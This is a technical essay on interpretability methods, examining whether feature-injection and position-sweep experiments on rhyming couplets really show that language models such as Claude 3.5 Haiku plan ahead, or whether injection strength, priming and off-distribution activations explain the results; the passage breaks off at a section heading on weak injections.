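# Confounds in planning interventions on language models: injection strength, off-distribution activations and lexical priming

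## The injection test for planning and three other explanations of its result

Language models write one word at a time, and how far ahead they plan is an open question. One way to test this is to add the model's internal representation of a word at an early point in the text, let the model continue writing, and check whether it reaches that word. Researchers usually run the test on rhyming couplets, because the first line restricts the last word of the second. If the added word appears at the end of the second line, the researcher may have replaced one plan with another. But a model can also write the same line without any plan, and a model that does plan can fail the test.

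### What an injection does inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, and marks such as line breaks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This procedure does not require the model to have chosen the seventh word of a line when it writes the first.

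Almost all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information already at the position. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the latest position with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, which is stored in the model. The result, called a logit, sets how likely that token is to come next.

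A vector added at a line break directly affects the prediction of only one token, the first of the new line. It can affect a word seven tokens later only if attention at later positions carries information forward from the line break.

The raw coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret, since a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer using a much longer list of mostly silent units. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

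$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $h$ is the input to the MLP layer, $\tilde{h}'$ is the imitation of its output, $f$ is an activation function, and training keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. In the good case it is active for one recognisable word or concept. The column of $W_{dec}$ that belongs to a feature is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) one feature can write to several later layers.

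To inject a feature, the researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and adds $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the layer's output while the model runs. Raising an inactive feature with decoder direction $d$ to the value $s$ adds the vector $s \cdot d$, where $s$ is the injection strength. Suppression is the same operation, but it lowers the feature's value, often below zero.

If the added vector reaches the last layer unaltered, it raises the logit of a token with unembedding vector $u$ by roughly $s(u \cdot d)$. Hanna and Ameisen label features partly by looking up which tokens have the largest $u \cdot d$. Adding a feature labelled "green" may therefore work partly by directly raising the logit of "green".

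### The couplet and the 25 poems

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic argued that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model, plans ahead. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that opened "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

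The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". To check, they computed an attribution graph, a map of which features raise which others, working backwards from the output "rabbit" through a CLT with 30 million features. But important parts of the circuit were on the line break before the second line. Features on the token "it" activated features for the sound of the rhyme, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break. The candidate features then helped activate features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

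An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give the line as "His hunger was a powerful habit" in *What's the plan?*. In another run, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that had played the equivalent role in a separate poem. This changed the last word. They also tried the intervention at other positions in the prompt, but it had an effect only at the line break.

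They then repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using a "rabbit" feature or a "green" feature. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The researchers note in a footnote that they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words, or the model does not always plan. If Haiku had a visible plan in about half the poems and the injection worked in 70% of cases, some of the successes probably came from poems with no visible plan to replace. The samples may differ, and if the transcoder misses features, Haiku may have planned in more than half the poems. Still, an injection seems able to succeed even when there is no plan to replace.

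Lindsey and colleagues print four example poems, all successes. The first lines end on "light", "fall", "delight" and "Claude". Without injection, Haiku's second lines rhyme or nearly rhyme with them. With "green" injected, the second lines all end on "green", and none of them rhymes. The lines with "rabbit" injected do not rhyme either, and one listed success, "Soft and slow like a timid hare", does not end on the injected word. Perhaps the count allowed near-synonyms, or perhaps the feature represents the animal more than the word.

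Losing the rhyme does not refute planning. If the rhyme affects the line only through the word that the model selects at the line break, replacing that word removes the rhyme's influence, and the line should end on "green" whatever the first line sounded like. But a strong enough push towards "green" would also override a rhyme that the model would otherwise have chosen only at the last moment. The examples do rule out that the injection merely tipped a choice between rhyming candidates, because "green" was never a candidate in these poems. The result is better evidence of the injected signal's strength than of any plan Haiku would have made without it.

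The suppression result is better evidence on this point. "Habit" rhymes, and its features were already active on the line break. Nobody injected it, so its appearance cannot be explained by injection making a word more probable. An improvising model might also choose "habit" as the next best rhyme once "rabbit" is suppressed, but it would have less reason to abandon "like a starving" several words earlier.

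The wording of the "green" lines is harder to judge. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" seems built for its ending, but "meadow" and "verdant" would also be likely if "green" had simply become more prominent everywhere. The other three lines put "and" before "green" ("wet and green", "vibrant and green", "helpful and green"), where nearly any adjective would fit.

### Forward and backward planning

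Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two conditions, which define what a success would have to look like. Both concern the model's internal representation of a token or concept $t$. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position after the next token. In backward planning, it also causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning earlier words that make $t$ fit.

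Their example of a representation that meets only the first condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have a representation of Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from saying "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital's name. Unless the Austin representation helps to produce "is", there is no backward planning. By contrast, when a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun that the model has not written yet.

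Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence because finding a future word in the activations is only weak evidence of planning. When a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) could probably predict many of the coming numbers, even though the task needs no planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. But when they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme at a substantial rate. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

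Papers use these terms differently. Maar and colleagues call it forward planning when an early position encodes properties of a later word. They require causation only for what they call successful planning, in which the intermediate words must also raise the likelihood of the goal. So a probe result that counts as forward planning for them would not meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition.

Under these definitions, the 70% figure bears only on the first condition, which is easy to satisfy. A signal that made "green" more likely at every position would satisfy it, because the model would then output "green" later on. The researchers also supplied the signal themselves, whereas the definition concerns representations that the model has without intervention. Whether the result shows planning therefore depends on the second condition and on what else could have produced the line.

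### What each explanation predicts

Three other explanations of the result need to be considered separately. In lexical priming, the injection makes the word, or words associated with it, more likely without the model composing the text to lead to it. In disruption, the added vector damages the processing that would have produced the original ending. In the third explanation, the injection puts the network into an off-distribution state, one unlike anything it produces on ordinary text, and this state makes the model produce the word through a process it never uses by itself.

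| Explanation | Last word of the line | Words before it | Same injection at another position | Another word injected at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The injected word, in its proper place at the end | They change so that the word fits | Little effect where the model keeps no plan | The line ends on that word and gets a different lead-up |
| Lexical priming | The injected word if no earlier slot took it, otherwise often the original rhyme | The word itself or its associates appear early, with no lasting preparation | An effect at many positions, largest just before the output | That word becomes likelier in the same way |
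| Disruption | The original word disappears, with no particular successor | Repetition, broken grammar or an abrupt change of course | Damage wherever the model holds something it needs | The same loss, even for a random vector of equal length |
| Off-distribution route | The injected word | They may fit or not | No firm prediction | Success for some words and failure for others, perhaps with a sudden onset as strength rises |

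The rows can combine. Damage may remove the original rhyme while priming supplies the new word, and the researcher then sees a clean swap.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found a nearly pure case of priming. He injected words into small open models at the line break, before they wrote the next line. Of the 1,545 lines in which the injected word appeared, 1,540 began with it. The injection changed the next token but not the line's ending. With "around" injected, a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the "about" in the poem's previous line.

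Haiku's lines do not fit that pattern, since "green" comes at the end. For priming to explain them, attention would have to keep copying some of the injected signal to later positions, so that the word stays likely until the grammar allows it. "Green" and "rabbit" both fit easily at the end of an English line, and the reported count covers only lines that end on the word. It would be useful to know how often "green" also appeared earlier. Hanna and Ameisen's results are a reason to take the priming explanation seriously. When they steered models towards nouns in the middle of simple stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, so steering can evidently produce a word without the preparation that backward planning requires.

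Priming can also conceal a plan. In the line about the beach, the old rhyme survived the injection, which would be expected if the model had improvised the ending, but also if it had planned the rhyme at the line break in a direction the injection didn't affect. Jacopin chose his features by their decoder directions, which favours features that make the model output a word immediately, and he concedes that his search would have missed a plan carried by other features.

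Disruption is a weak explanation of the "green" result, because there is no reason for damage to the model to produce "green" in one set of runs and "rabbit" in another. It is more plausible when the only evidence is that the original word disappears, as in suppression experiments, because almost any damage would have that effect. Finding an effect only at the line break does not rule out disruption. Lindsey and colleagues observe that Haiku often stores important information on line breaks and punctuation, so damage there should impair the output more than damage in the middle of a phrase.

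Broken text can even be counted as a success, because a line that only repeats the target word still ends on it. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard makes a model use the target word where it does not belong, or output nothing else. The lines that Lindsey and colleagues print are fluent, so this did not happen in those four poems.

The same damage makes failures hard to interpret. The injection may successfully replace a model's plan but also disrupt the grammar or attention needed to complete the rest of the line. If the injected word doesn't appear for that reason, the researcher learns about the effect of injection strength but very little about planning.

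The off-distribution explanation is the hardest of the three to distinguish from planning, because it can reproduce everything in the planning row, including a well-prepared ending. Training shapes how a network responds to the states that occur in training. If an injection creates a state that never occurs there, the later layers still process it, and their computation may lead to "green" in an orderly way without being part of how the model writes poems. Suppression has the same problem. With the common ReLU activation function, a feature's value cannot fall below zero, so setting it to a negative number creates a combination of feature values that the transcoder could never produce on real text.

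Other experiments by Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the worry about injection strength has some basis in Haiku. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, they raised the synonym features to six times their natural activation, which they call an unnatural strength, although the switch took hold at about four times. When they changed which place's capital the model named, they needed larger injections if the new place was not a US state. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit. Jacopin reports that the study gives no numerical strength for the poem injections. In favour of the planning reading, the "green" feature came from a poem in which it had the same role, so it is less foreign to the new poem than an arbitrary vector would be.

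An unnatural state can also make a real plan look absent. The model's own plan may involve many features at once, and a single decoder direction may copy it too poorly for later layers to act on. Injecting at the line break also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the last word of the first line still carries the old rhyme, and later tokens can attend to both positions. Maar and colleagues conjecture that some information bypasses the line break in this way and weakens the effect of steering there. In their tests on 23 models, steering at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in every model, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Injecting only at the line break would therefore have revealed little sign of planning in the other models.

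## Where the injection is made: position sweeps and control positions

An injection can appear to work at some token positions and not at others. To find where it works, researchers use a position sweep, in which they repeat the same intervention at every token of a prompt and compare the effects. If a model stores its plan at a single token, the intervention should work there and have little effect elsewhere.

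### The sweep on Claude 3.5 Haiku

To run a sweep, researchers fix the prompt, the features to suppress and inject, and the injection strength. They intervene at the first token only, run the model, and record the probability of the injected word at the point where the rhyme is due. They then repeat this for each remaining token in the prompt, one at a time, which gives a curve with one probability per token.

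Lindsey and colleagues ran a sweep on the carrot couplet. At each token, they steered down the "rabbit" and "habit" features, steered up the "green" feature, and recorded the probability of a different last word. Only steering at the line break had an effect. In a later experiment they resampled the whole second line, so here they presumably left the words before the last one unchanged. If so, the sweep is evidence only about forward planning, because the model could not rewrite the words before "green".

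The result counts against the simplest form of priming, in which the injected vector directly raises the logit of "green". An added vector directly affects only the prediction of the next token, so this kind of priming should work best right before the rhyme word and hardly at all at the line break. The opposite happened in Haiku, so attention must have carried something from the line break to the end of the line.

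The injection probably did nothing at the last token because of the kind of feature injected. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "green" feature as active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, and their attribution graph has separate features at the end of the line for outputting "rabbit". A feature that responds to a word in the text need not make the model output that word next. If the decoder direction of the "green" feature has little effect on the logits, injecting it at the end of the line would fail whether or not the model plans. The sweep still rules out a direct effect on the output. But the end of the line is a poor control position (a place where researchers expect no plan and make the same injection for comparison), because this feature may be unable to act there.

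### Whether the other positions received the same dose

In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues add that the planning features are active only on the line break. This matters because of how they usually suppress a feature, which is to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. If a feature with decoder direction $d$ has activation $a_i$ at position $i$, setting it to $-m a_i$ adds the vector

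$$-(1+m)\,a_i\,d$$

to the residual stream. Where $a_i$ is zero, this vector is zero for any multiplier $m$. Under this rule the suppression of "rabbit" and "habit" would have done nothing outside the line break. The sweep would then have compared a full intervention at the line break with half an intervention everywhere else.

The researchers may instead have taken a fixed amount from the line break and subtracted it at every position, so that each token received the same vector. At the other tokens, this would have pushed inactive features below zero, which is a different operation from removing an active plan. Lindsey and colleagues don't state which rule they used for the sweep, or at what strengths. They also don't describe a sweep with "green" alone, which would have avoided the problem because "green" was foreign to every position in the couplet.

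The missing suppression could matter a great deal. Jacopin repeated the intervention without suppression in three tests on small Qwen3 models. The injection alone kept 96% of the effect in one test, about 33% in another and about 7% in the last. If suppression matters as much in Haiku as it did in the last test, a sweep that applied it at only one position would show a single peak there for that reason alone.

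The ambiguity affects only the comparison between positions, not the effects at the line break itself, such as the switch to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there.

### The same sweep on small open models

Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original sweep. In September 2026 Jacopin published a stress test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. He used six open cross-layer transcoders from two independent sources. His main sweeps covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

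He split the original result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break before the new line, and features there represent the planned word before the model writes the line. The first claim could also be true of a model that improvises, if the position were the one right before the rhyme word, so the evidence for planning comes from the other two.

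Jacopin compared the decoder direction of every feature with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and kept the features that pointed at ordinary English words. He could not trace back from a finished line, as Anthropic did, because no tools existed for doing this with these transcoders on his hardware. He then grouped the features by rhyme using a pronouncing dictionary. For the smaller of his two Gemma transcoders, this produced 287 features, with 35 rhyme groups covering 98 words. These output-directed features differ from the "green" feature in Haiku, which came from a circuit that was active several words before the rhyme.

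The prompts are four-line poems that stop just before the last word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", so the missing word should rhyme with "about". The poems have several lines because the models never rhymed on bare prompts, whereas a few lines of verse in front raised the rate to 78%. At a single token, Jacopin set the features of the expected rhyme group to $-s$ and a feature for another word, such as "around", to $+s$. He repeated this at each of the prompt's 20 to 32 tokens and at eight strengths $s$ from 0.5 to 100, recording the probability that the injected word would come next.

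All seven curves were flat except at one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before that in the other. In the "around" example, the probability stayed near $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at every earlier token and rose to 0.48 at the last one.

Jacopin also examined 444 earlier sweeps on Gemma and Llama, each combining a prompt with one injected feature. He counted an effect as detectable if the highest value in a sweep was more than ten times its median. All 247 sweeps that met this threshold peaked at the last token. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the sweeps reuse four prompts per transcoder and many of the injected features are similar. In 29 sweeps the highest value fell on a line break, but the curves were all so flat that these maxima were probably noise.

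Each prompt also contained three line breaks, one of them directly before the unfinished line, where the planning site is in Haiku. Injecting at a line break did not move the injected word off its baseline at any strength in the seven main combinations. In the 444 sweeps, the best value at a line break was at most 3.3 times the median.

The claim about a single position therefore held in these models, but the position was different. The smaller models may not plan. Hanna and Ameisen steered rhyme features in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the two Qwen3 sizes that Jacopin used, and found that this changed a line's wording no more than random sampling did.

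### Large ratios and small probabilities

Jacopin sorts the effects into three tiers by the probability that the injected word finally reaches. An effect is behavioural if this is at least 0.1, marginal between 0.001 and 0.1, and "logit-only" below 0.001, where the change is measurable but does not show up in the text. His results for the seven combinations were:

| Model | Transcoder | Expected rhyme | Baseline probability | Highest probability | Ratio | Tier |
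|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 features | -out | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | behavioural |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 features | -ee | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.853 | 806,260 | behavioural |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | -ation | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.009 | 33,860 | marginal |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 157 | logit-only |
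| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.4 | logit-only |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.4 | logit-only |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.8 | logit-only |

The marginal result shows that a ratio can be misleading. The intervention made the injected word 33,860 times likelier, but this only raised its probability from about one in 3.7 million to about one in 110 (0.009). A word that starts at 0.2 can become at most five times likelier, because its probability can't exceed 1. The size of a ratio depends mostly on how unlikely the word was before the intervention, and researchers can make it larger by injecting a word that makes no sense in the poem.

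The choice of feature matters as much. In the marginal combination, Jacopin first injected the leading feature of the rhyme group, which gave a ratio of only 3.5. Switching to the feature closest to the word he was measuring raised the ratio to 33,860.

The same caution applies to the 247 detectable sweeps, because the threshold of ten times the median is also a ratio. Only 28 of them, about 6% of all 444 sweeps, reached the behavioural tier, where the effect is large enough to change what the model writes with any regularity. By comparison, Lindsey and colleagues reported that 70% of lines ended on the injected word. All 28 sweeps peaked at the last token, so the result about position doesn't depend on the weak cases.

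### The corrected replication claim

Jacopin (2026) had already published some of these sweeps in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, with the stronger interpretation that they replicated the planning site in Haiku. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to a decision early and never corrects it. In the first version of the paper, he called the last token of the prompt "the planning site", although in Haiku the planning site was the line break.

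He corrected this in a note added to the second version in July 2026. He writes that he replicated the finding that a single position is effective, but not which position it is, because the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in his models. He now calls the last token the commitment site. He also withdraws an analysis that had found rhyme features active at that token. The code had read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the layer, and with the right input the activations were exactly zero.

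In the appendix, Jacopin says that 62% to 85% of his sweeps peaked at the last token and that this matches the roughly 70% in Haiku. The two figures are not comparable, because the Haiku figure is the share of poems whose line ended on the injected word, while his is the share of sweeps that peaked at the last token, however low the peak. He acknowledges in a table note in the main text that Lindsey and colleagues report no comparable rate.

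### Looking for rhyme features on the line break

An injection could fail at the line break because the researcher chose the wrong features. To check for this, Jacopin surveyed all the features active at the line breaks, at ordinary mid-line tokens, and at the last token. He counted a feature as plan-like if its decoder direction had at least two words from the coming rhyme's group among its top 20 tokens, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the target word.

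Plan-like features were not clearly concentrated at line breaks, where they should be more common if the models stored the rhyme there. In Gemma they made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of lines, and in Llama the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. In three of the five Qwen3 combinations the rate was higher at line breaks, for example 0.758% against 0.692%, although Jacopin writes that it never is. These differences are small and he used one prompt per combination, so they don't amount to evidence of a plan.

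The census would also miss a plan whose features do not point at rhyming words. The features in Haiku may be like this, since they have to pass through later processing before they affect the output. Jacopin therefore replaced the whole activation at the line break in Gemma with one from another poem, which requires no choice of features. The rhyme again stayed in place.

The census also found that none of the features Jacopin suppressed or injected was active beforehand at the last token, where the intervention works, in any of the seven combinations. Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ removes nothing and adds a second vector that points away from the expected rhyme. His sweeps therefore test the effect of adding two vectors to a model, not the effect of removing a plan.

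### Causal leverage

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the stress test offered a simpler explanation for the peak at the last token. Jacopin had selected features that point at output words. At the last token such a feature can affect the output directly, while at any earlier token its effect has to pass through attention. The peak may therefore mark the position where an injection most affects the output, which need not be where the model selects the rhyme.

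Leverage can be written as a derivative. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ and $\ell$ the logit of the target word at the point where the rhyme is due. A small injection of direction $d$ at strength $s$ changes the logit by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx s\, d \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sweep adds the same vector $s\,d$ at every position, but the derivative varies with position. At the last token, it includes the target's unembedding vector because the residual stream there feeds directly into the output. At an earlier token, it includes only contributions that attention carries to later positions.

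Attention weights differ widely between positions. An attention head computes its output at a later token $t$ as a weighted sum over earlier positions. If $a_{t,i}$ is the weight on position $i$ and $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, the injection changes this sum by $a_{t,i}\,s\,W_V d$, as long as the weights stay the same. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) works through a case with two positions that receive a quarter and three quarters of a head's attention. Steering only the position that receives a quarter takes four times the strength to match the effect of steering both. In a position sweep at constant strength, the effective strength is therefore lower at tokens that later tokens barely attend to.

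The number of layers after the injection also matters. An injection in the last layer at an earlier token cannot affect the rhyme, because no later attention layer can carry it forward. This limit affected some of the sweeps on open models. In the standard test for the larger Gemma transcoder, Jacopin injected a "can" feature from the last of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. For features like this one, the curve at the line break had to be flat. He acknowledges this and responds with a feature from layer 16, which has nine attention layers after it. Its effect was still concentrated at the last token, but the probability there rose to only 0.00036, so this control shows where a very weak effect is largest.

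He also injected random features and directions. Their effects were also largest at the last token, but far smaller than those of the rhyme features. He concludes that the location of the peak is generic and only its height depends on the rhyme features. He thinks the informative result of the sweep is the lack of any effect at the line break.

Even that result is hard to interpret. The sweeps covered every token, including the last word of the third line. Maar and colleagues could shift the rhyme from this kind of position in all their models, including the smallest, with one billion parameters. In the sweeps, injecting there had as little effect as injecting at the line breaks. These features are therefore probably poorly suited to changing a rhyme from a distance, which could equally explain why they failed at the line break.

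Output-directed features normally work best next to the output. That tendency can't explain why the injection in Haiku worked only at the line break, which strengthens the result in one respect. But if later tokens attend heavily to the line break, almost any word injected there could appear in the rest of the line. Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly an unrelated signal at the line break affects the ending.

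Positions also differ in leverage in tasks without rhyme. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) scores each earlier position by the first-order effect that steering there would have on the next token. Steering at the highest-scoring positions worked better than steering at random ones in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Steering at the lowest-scoring positions was 15.5% worse than random. So the same direction can work at one token and fail at another even when no plan is involved.

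Steering closer to the output can have a weaker effect. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered a three-billion-parameter Llama model that was writing multiple-choice questions, to make it put the correct answer under a different letter. Steering at the final token had weaker and less stable effects than steering at the token before it. The researchers suggest that the directions they extracted at the final token contained less information. If so, the difference came from the directions as much as from the positions.

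### The last word of the first line

The same difficulty affects the most extensive comparison of positions in couplets. Maar and colleagues steered with mean differences. For a rhyme family $C_1$ and a target family $C_2$, they computed

$$v^{(l,i)} = m\left(\bar{x}^{(l)}_i(C_2) - \bar{x}^{(l)}_i(C_1)\right)$$

where $\bar{x}^{(l)}_i$ is the average activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ over first lines from that family, and $m$ is 1.5. They added the vector at a single token, which was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Because they extracted a separate vector for each position, a weak result at the line break could mean that the position has little influence, or that its activations contain little information about the rhyme.

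Steering at the last word worked mostly in the lower layers. Only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B showed a pronounced effect at the line break, where steering worked in the middle layers and was somewhat less effective than at the last word. Maar and colleagues attribute this difference in effectiveness to rhyme information flowing around the line break.

Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B both provide direct evidence that the second line depends on the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the steering effect to the second line, and throughout that line they attend only to these two tokens. Gemma3 27B could no longer complete the couplet well when attention to both tokens was blocked. It still could with only one blocked, though its lines prepared the rhyme best when both were available.

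The sweep on Haiku doesn't settle whether the same is true of that model. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations on the last word of the first line. The sweep found no effect outside the line break, but it steered features for whole words, whereas the attribution graph shows features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Steering the "rabbit" feature down at a token that represents only the sound "it" would probably not change much. The finding that only the line break matters is therefore limited to three word features, and changing the rhyme sound at "it" might have worked just as well.

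The choice of layer can also change which position appears effective. Ma and Rui repeated the mean-difference test at all layers in three large models. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the last word was effective in the early layers. Near layer 30, the last word's effect fell and the line break's effect rose, until steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word remained effective at every layer they tested, and the line break's effect never rose above noise. A position sweep at a single layer of Gemma would therefore have shown either the last word or the line break to be the effective site, depending on the layer.

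Both of the other models are larger than Gemma, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break. This weakens the simplest interpretation of the sweeps on small models, that the site moves to the line break once a model is big enough.

### What a control position has to match

A control position should resemble the supposed planning site in everything except the plan. It should hold the same kind of token, so a line break should be compared with another line break. It should also be about as far from the target word, receive similar attention from later tokens, and have the same number of layers left after the injection. The added vector should be the same size relative to the activation it changes. Otherwise, a weak effect at the control position may only mean that an injection there has little influence on anything.

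Suppression also requires the feature to be active at the control position. In Haiku, the planning features were active only on the line break, so no control position met this requirement. Injection is the fairer comparison in such a case, and the researcher has to report its strength in absolute terms.

Using the same strength for every placement doesn't make the conditions comparable, because a steering factor that is moderate in one placement can be destructive in another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest usable factor for different placements, judged by when the output starts to break down. For a Gemma model, it was 50 when the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, and 5 when they steered all of its tokens. This compares one token with many, so it doesn't show how strongly individual positions can be steered.

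Even finding the corresponding token in each model takes care. Ma and Rui note that model families tokenize the end of a line differently, so the last word is one position further back in Gemma than in Qwen and Llama. Someone who steers "the token before the line break" in all three would hit the rhyme word in Qwen and Llama but probably a comma in Gemma.

The line break after the second line of a couplet is close to a good control, because it is the same token in a similar place but no rhyme has to follow it. Maar and colleagues used it as a comparison for a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". Across 100 couplets, the feature was also regularly active on the line break after the first line, but not on the one after the second. The closest equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on line breaks, and Llama's rhyme can't be steered from there. Leverage cannot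 explain this pattern of activations, because they were measured without any intervention.

The second line break is less suitable for injections because the rhyme is already complete by then. It may be easier to keep the position and change the text. A researcher could inject "green" at the line break of a couplet and at a line break in unrhymed prose, with lines of similar length and a similar amount of attention to the break. If the next line ended on "green" equally often in both, success in the couplet would provide little evidence about how the model plans a rhyme.

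## How strong the injection is

An injection at the right position can still fail because the added vector is too small. It can also succeed only because the vector is so large that almost any model would produce the word. To interpret a result, readers need to know how large the vector was and how the researchers chose that size.

### Fixed multipliers, natural multiples and relative strength

Let $h$ be the activation at the chosen position, $d$ the injected direction and $s$ the strength. The injection replaces $h$ with

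$$h' = h + s\,d.$$

Some researchers, such as Jacopin, report $s$ itself as a fixed multiplier. At strength 25, he adds 25 times a feature's decoder direction. The multiplier means little without the length of $d$, which training a transcoder doesn't fix. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's methods paper for the Haiku study, trains a CLT to reproduce the MLP outputs while penalising each feature for the product of its activation and the length of its decoder vectors. If a feature had decoder vectors twice as long and activations half as large, neither the outputs nor the penalty would change, but the same $s$ would add a vector twice as long.

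Other researchers state the strength as a multiple of the feature's natural activation $a$, which is its value on ordinary text where it is active. A multiple of 7 means $s = 7a$. The multiple doesn't depend on the arbitrary length of $d$, because a longer $d$ comes with a smaller $a$, and it shows how far the feature is from its usual range. When the feature is already active in the prompt, its final value differs from the amount added, so raising it from $a$ to $5a$ adds only $4a\,d$.

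Relative strength compares the added vector with the activation it changes:

$$r = \frac{|s\,d|}{|h|}.$$

The ratio $r$ of the injection's length to the activation's length can be compared across models, layers and transcoders, but it doesn't show whether the change is a normal size for that feature. If a feature normally contributes 1% of an activation's length, an injection at $r = 0.3$ is 30 times the feature's usual size.

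### What normalisation does to the added vector

Before each attention or MLP layer, a typical transformer normalises the input, roughly by dividing the vector by its length. A longer vector therefore doesn't give the layer a larger input. It only changes the mixture. If the added vector is at right angles to $h$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

$$|h'| = |h|\sqrt{1+r^2}.$$

After normalisation, the original content has $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its former size, and the injected part has size $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$.

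| Relative strength $r$ | Growth in length | Original content after normalisation | Injected content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 times | 99.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1.04 times | 96% | 29% |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 3.16 times | 32% | 95% |
| 10 | 10.05 times | 10% | 99.5% |

(The squares of the two percentages add up to 1, not the percentages themselves.)

At $r = 0.1$, the next layer gets almost exactly the input it would have had without the injection. Raising $r$ from 3 to 10 increases the injected content by less than five percentage points but cuts the original content by two thirds. Above a relative strength of about 3, further increases mostly remove what the model had stored at that position.

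The vectors $d$ and $h$ are only approximately perpendicular. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the injection multiplies the activation's length by $\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$. Suppressing an active feature usually means adding a vector that points partly against $h$, so $c$ is negative and the activation may get shorter. If it does, normalisation scales up its other components.

The total injection can also be larger than the stated strength suggests. In his Llama combination, Jacopin set four features to $-s$ and one to $+s$. If the five directions were equally long and at right angles, the total would be $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) times as long as a single injection. He applied these changes at every layer from the feature's own layer onwards. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer while the model runs can count its effect twice, because a change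 in one layer may already cause part of the change in the next. They avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, and holding the layers in a chosen range to those values. A strength of 10 may therefore be a larger intervention in one implementation than in another.

### Weak injections and sudden thresholds

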